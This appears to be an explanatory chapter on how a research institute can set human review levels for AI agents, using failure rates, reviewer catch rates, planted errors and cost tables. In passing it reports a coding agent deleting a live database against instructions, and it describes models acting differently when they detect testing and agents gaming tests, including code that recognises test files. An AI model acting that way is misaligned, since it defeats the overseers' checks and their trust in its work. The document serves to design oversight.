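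The report from an international AI safety meeting that Singapore hosted in May 2026 goes a little further. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and sets out ten principles for managing agents. The tenth, on human oversight, calls for human decisions at defined points, matched to how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. People can approve actions in advance, monitor them, review them in batches or use AI to help with oversight. An organisation can relax its approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, rather than granting autonomy by default.

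This is the idea behind staged release. Like Utah's agreement with Doctronic, it sets no threshold for "reliable". An institute could set one with a five-step procedure. The example below uses an institute that runs about 200 agent analyses a year.

### Step 1: Describe the delegation

The institute first records the autonomy profile, using the six dimensions that may predict failure. Then it needs to know how much harm a failure could do.

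Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes five criteria for deciding how much autonomy to allow in software security:

- **Consequence:** how serious a mistake would be.
- **Reversibility:** whether someone can undo it, and how quickly.
- **Time-criticality:** whether a decision is due before a competent person could review it.
- **Verifiability:** whether a check exists that is independent of the agent.
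- **Adversarial exposure:** whether an attacker could influence what the agent reads.

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important factor. His example is a coding agent that deleted a company's live database in 2025 despite an instruction to change nothing. A stored copy saved the data. In research, a draft is easy to correct, but a published estimate is hard to correct once a ministry has used it. The same analysis may therefore need more review before publication than it did as a draft.

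Under Ghanem's rules, an agent may run without supervision only if its actions are easy to undo, a mistake would do little harm, a strong independent check exists, and attackers can't influence its inputs. If checks are weak and the consequences serious, the agent should only advise. Ghanem argues for these rules but reports no experiment testing them.

### Step 2: Estimate the failure rate

For a new kind of delegation, reviewers read every run closely at first. They won't find every flaw, so the institute has to correct the count:

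failure rate ≈ flawed runs found / (runs reviewed × catch rate)

If reviewers catch 60% of flawed runs and find flaws in 6 of 50 runs, the estimated failure rate is 6 / (50 × 0.6), or 20%. This assumes that someone has confirmed each flaw.

Fifty runs is a small sample, and an obvious objection to the procedure is that most institutes will never have enough runs. Reviewers found flaws in six of the 50, so in the long term they could find flaws in anywhere from 4.5% to 24% of runs. After the correction, the failure rate could be between about 8% and 41%, or 15 to 81 flawed analyses a year. The institute can plan for the upper end of this range until more runs narrow it. It can also combine results from delegations that use the same model and have similar profiles.

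Another objection is that agents may behave differently when tested. Models can sometimes recognise a test, so trial tasks may make an agent look more reliable than it is. The institute can reduce this problem by basing its estimate on real work, recording every run in the same way, and choosing which runs to review only after they have finished. The agent then has no obvious way to tell which runs will be reviewed. These measures would still not catch an agent that behaves well whenever it detects any recording.

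### Step 3: Choose approval points and review materials

An approval point is most useful when a decision affects the result, the reviewer can judge it, and a mistake would be hard to fix in a later review. The choice of a statistical model qualifies if someone approves it before the estimates exist. Reformatting a table doesn't qualify, because someone can correct the format at any time.

The institute can require the minimum review package for reviews after the run, but the reviewer also has to be able to use it. Ghanem lists seven conditions for effective review and a way to measure each. The table adapts them to research.

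| Condition | What the institute can measure |
|---|---|
| The reviewer could do the task unaided | Share of planted errors found without AI help |
| There is enough time | Typical review time compared with the time available; length of the queue |
| The evidence is at hand | Number of records with missing items |
| The reviewer forms a view before seeing the agent's | Share of reviews with a view recorded first, and how often it differs |
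| The reviewer stays alert | Catch rate for planted errors over time; rejections compared with the agent's failure rate |
| The reviewer is independent of the team that builds or runs the agent | Reporting lines and conflicts of interest |
| Someone can stop the work | Time taken to stop an agent in a drill |

Comparing a reviewer's rejection rate with the agent's failure rate requires no planted errors. Suppose the agent fails on 20% of runs and the reviewer rejects one run in 100. Even if every rejection is correct, the reviewer has caught at most 1 in 20 of the flawed runs. Ghanem thinks an approver who doesn't meet the conditions should not count as oversight.

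The seven conditions draw on earlier research into automation bias and deskilling, but nobody has shown that meeting them all produces a particular catch rate, so the institute has to measure its own.

### Step 4: Measure the catch rate with planted errors

Someone outside the review team inserts known errors into a few runs, keeps a sealed list of them, and removes the errors before anything leaves the institute. Some runs should contain no known errors, because otherwise a reviewer who flags everything would get a perfect score.

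Small numbers also make it hard to estimate how many errors reviewers catch. If the institute plants an error in one trace in 20, it plants ten a year. Reviewers who find eight of the ten have an estimated catch rate of 80%, but the true rate could be from about 44% to 97%. Narrowing the margin to about 10 percentage points on either side would take around 60 planted errors, or six years. Planting errors more often would lead reviewers to expect them, so it would be better to share the exercise with other institutes that use similar agents and review methods.

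Planted errors can also be easier to find than real ones. Ghanem's "coincident-failure ratio" measures this:

ρ = (share of the agent's own flaws missed) / (share of planted flaws missed)

The ratio ρ is the share of the agent's own errors that reviewers miss, divided by the share of planted errors they miss. A value of 1 means that reviewers are equally good at finding both. If they miss 20% of planted errors but 50% of the agent's own, ρ is 2.5, and the institute should plan for a catch rate of 50% instead of 80%. A second team can estimate what reviewers miss in real work by examining a few of the same runs in much more depth. That team will also miss some flaws, so the true ratio may be higher.

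Ghanem recommends measuring ρ separately for each kind of flaw, since a reviewer may be good at spotting coding errors but poor at spotting unsuitable methods. The planted errors should also be secret and change regularly, so that nobody can prepare for them.

The objection about agents that recognise tests is weaker here, because this step tests the reviewers, and the agent has finished its work before anyone plants an error.

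### How much review 200 runs need

With a failure rate and a catch rate, the institute can compare review policies:

failures caught = runs × failure rate × share reviewed × catch rate

Suppose 20% of the 200 runs are flawed, so there are 40 failures to find. If people review every run quickly and catch 30% of failures, they find

200 × 0.20 × 1.00 × 0.30 = 12

If they review a random 40% of the runs thoroughly and catch 80%, they find

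200 × 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 12.8, or about 13

These inputs are illustrative, as are the review times in the table.

| Policy | Caught | Missed | Reviewer hours | Hours per failure caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every run, 1 hour each | 12 | 28 | 200 | 17 |
| 40% of runs, 2 hours each | 13 | 27 | 160 | 13 |
| 40% of runs, 4 hours each | 13 | 27 | 320 | 25 |
| Every run, 4 hours each | 32 | 8 | 800 | 25 |

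Reviewing fewer runs saves time only if a thorough review takes less than 2.5 times as long as a quick one. The argument for reviewing fewer runs also assumes that the catch rate rises from 30% to 80%. Ghanem hypothesizes that sampling will catch more than approving every action when there are many actions. This hypothesis would be wrong if people approving every action maintained their catch rate as the number of actions grew.

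The two policies catch about the same number of flawed analyses, but thorough review leaves most of the remaining ones among the analyses that nobody read. After a quick review of everything, 188 analyses have passed and 28 of them, or 15%, are flawed. After a thorough review of 80, about 67 have passed and roughly 5% of those are flawed, as are 20% of the 120 that nobody read. An institute that publishes only reviewed analyses would therefore publish a much smaller share of flawed work with thorough review. If it also publishes the unread ones, the two policies are nearly equal.

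The institute can improve on a random sample by using the autonomy profiles. Suppose 80 of the runs have risky profiles and a failure rate of 35%, while the other 120 have a rate of 10%, so there are still 40 failures in total. Reviewing 64 of the risky runs and 16 of the others would catch about 19 failures, compared with 13 from a random 80. Without the 16 lower-risk reviews, the institute would not learn if that group became less safe.

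### When review costs more than it saves

If each run saves six hours of a researcher's work before review, the total is 1,200 hours a year. The next table subtracts the time spent on review and the time lost to missed failures. It leaves out the time spent repairing the failures that reviewers catch.

| Policy | Hours saved if a missed failure costs 10 hours | Hours saved if it costs 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
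| No review | 800 | −400 |
| Every run, 1 hour each | 720 | −120 |
| 40% of runs, 4 hours each | 608 | −208 |
| Every run, 4 hours each | 320 | 80 |

If each missed failure wastes little time, the institute saves the most time by reviewing nothing, though it would still need to check a small sample of runs to know the failure rate. If each missed failure wastes 40 hours, only thorough review of every run still saves time. Above 50 hours, even that policy loses time, and the institute should do the work itself until the agent improves or review gets faster.

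Estimates of the harm from a missed failure should include the time other people lose. If a false result leads three other groups to do a month of useless work, the institute may never notice, but the lost time is still a reason for more review.

### Step 5: Loosen or tighten

Before it sees the results, the institute should decide what would change the review requirement. For example, it might move from reading every run to reading 40% once it can show that fewer than 5% of runs are flawed, and return to full review after a single serious failure. Ghanem recommends that a named person make and record each decision to change the requirement. Ghanem also advises letting agents do more kinds of work without asking, as the evidence allows, instead of reviewing each request less carefully.

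The hardest objection to any such rule is that research errors can take years to surface. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, several mathematicians needed two months of intensive checking to find a critical gap, which he then spent about a year repairing. A false step in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification relies on, went unnoticed until Axiom's project found it in 2026. These cases show that a year without complaints is very weak evidence that a result is sound, although people wrote both proofs, so they don't show how long agents' errors last.

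An institute therefore has to adjust its reviews using measurements it can make before corrections appear, such as the failure rate in close readings and the catch rate for planted errors. Each year, it can also re-examine ten randomly chosen results from earlier years with the best tools then available, but only if it has kept the full review packages. If it also keeps a list of later projects that used each result, it can warn the researchers on those projects when it finds an error.

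### Optimising code against a reliable test

Suppose the political scientist's institute has a program that takes six hours to clean each new wave of a survey, and asks an agent to make it faster without changing its output. The agent can choose any method and make hundreds of attempts while seeing its score. But the question is fixed, a test can compare the new output with the old, and anyone can restore the previous version. If the agent has no access to outside material, Ghanem's rules would let it run without supervision.

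People should spend most of their review time checking the test before the run. They can plant errors in the program and see whether the test catches them. If it rejects 49 of 50 broken versions, its catch rate is about 98%. At that rate, if 20% of 200 optimised versions are faulty, fewer than one faulty version would be expected to pass, compared with 27 or 28 under the first two review policies.

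The 98% may be too optimistic, because an agent that tries hundreds of versions against the same test is likely to find its gaps. The institute should keep some test cases hidden from the agent and time the winning version again on new data, since the fastest of many attempts may have been fastest partly by luck. A person could then read one in 20 accepted versions to look for shortcuts, such as code that recognises the test files.

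### Compiling a literature table

Next, the political scientist asks an agent for a table of 120 studies on immigration and welfare, with eight facts about each, such as the country, the sample size and the main estimate. That makes 960 entries. The agent decides which papers to include, but each entry has a source that someone can check. She could start with a failure rate of about 18%, the share of statements drawn from the literature that were inaccurate in the Kosmos evaluation.

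The reviewer should approve the search terms and the definition of each table column before the agent starts. The agent must then give a page number and a short quotation for every entry. Software can confirm that each paper exists and contains the quotation, but a person has to judge whether the quotation supports the entry.

If compiling the table by hand would take half an hour per paper, the agent saves up to 60 hours. Checking every entry at two minutes each would take 32 hours, while checking 100 random entries would take less than three and a half hours. If she finds four errors in that sample and her catch rate is 90%, the whole table probably contains about 43 errors. That may be good enough for background reading. For a calculation that pools the main estimates, she should also check all 120 of them, which would take four more hours.

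Checking entries can't reveal papers that the agent missed. Before opening the table, she could list 20 relevant papers she already knows. If 17 of them appear in it, the agent found 85% of her list, and roughly 21 relevant papers may be missing from the table. The true number is probably higher, because the papers she knows are likely to be well known and easy to find.

### Causal analysis of an unfamiliar dataset

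Finally, she gives an agent a set of municipal registers that nobody at the institute has used and asks whether immigration reduces support for local welfare spending. The agent can choose the measures, the sample and the model, and can see every estimate as it works. No outside test of the answer exists, and a council might act on it. Under Ghanem's rules, the agent should only advise, and a person should decide what to conclude.

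She should also assume a high failure rate. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, 88% of the runs without human approval on the least familiar dataset had a critical failure. The requirement would therefore cover every run:

1. She approves the question and the plan before any estimates exist.
2. Fixed code builds the dataset and calculates the main estimate.
3. A reviewer with no stake in the result reads the list of runs and the full trace.
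4. A second analyst answers the question from the raw data without seeing the agent's answer.
5. Nobody releases the result until she and the reviewer have explained any disagreement.

If the analysis would have taken her 80 hours and these steps take 30, she saves 50 hours. If the steps take 80 hours, she might as well do the analysis herself.

This delegation may never qualify for lighter review. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 5% of runs are flawed takes about 60 runs without a known flaw, or about 75 if reviewers catch 80% of failures. At five such analyses a year, 75 runs would take 15 years. She could much sooner loosen review of individual parts, such as the code that counts how many residents remain after each cleaning step.

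### What returns each delegation to full review

| Delegation | Events that restore full review |
|---|---|
| Optimising code | Someone changes the test; the agent gains access to the hidden cases; a faulty version passes; the survey's format changes |
| Literature table | The agent invents a paper; errors exceed the agreed limit; the search moves to a new subject, language or database |
| Causal analysis | The whole analysis is already under full review; a released part returns to it if a count doesn't match the raw data or the dataset changes |
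| All three | A new model version, new tools or substantially different instructions |

Full review of the code means that a person reads every accepted version and rechecks the test. Full review of the table means checking every entry.

A new model version can be better on average and still fail in ways that reviewers don't expect, so Ghanem would repeat the measurements after every change of model. Even a routine update can be disruptive. When the Fermat proof moved to a newer version of Lean and the matching library, 5,672 of its 29,511 proof files, or 19%, needed individual repair. Lean exposed those problems by rejecting the files, but an agent doing causal analysis would still produce a neat report after an update even if its method had got worse.

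Returning to full review is also slow. At 200 runs a year, reading 50 runs takes three months, and the agent's developer may release another model before the institute has finished. The institute could keep using one version for a year, if the developer allows that, or it could give the new version 50 old tasks whose flaws reviewers have already studied, which would take days. Some of the results may have been published, so the new model might know the answers, and the institute would still need to read its first few runs on new work in full.
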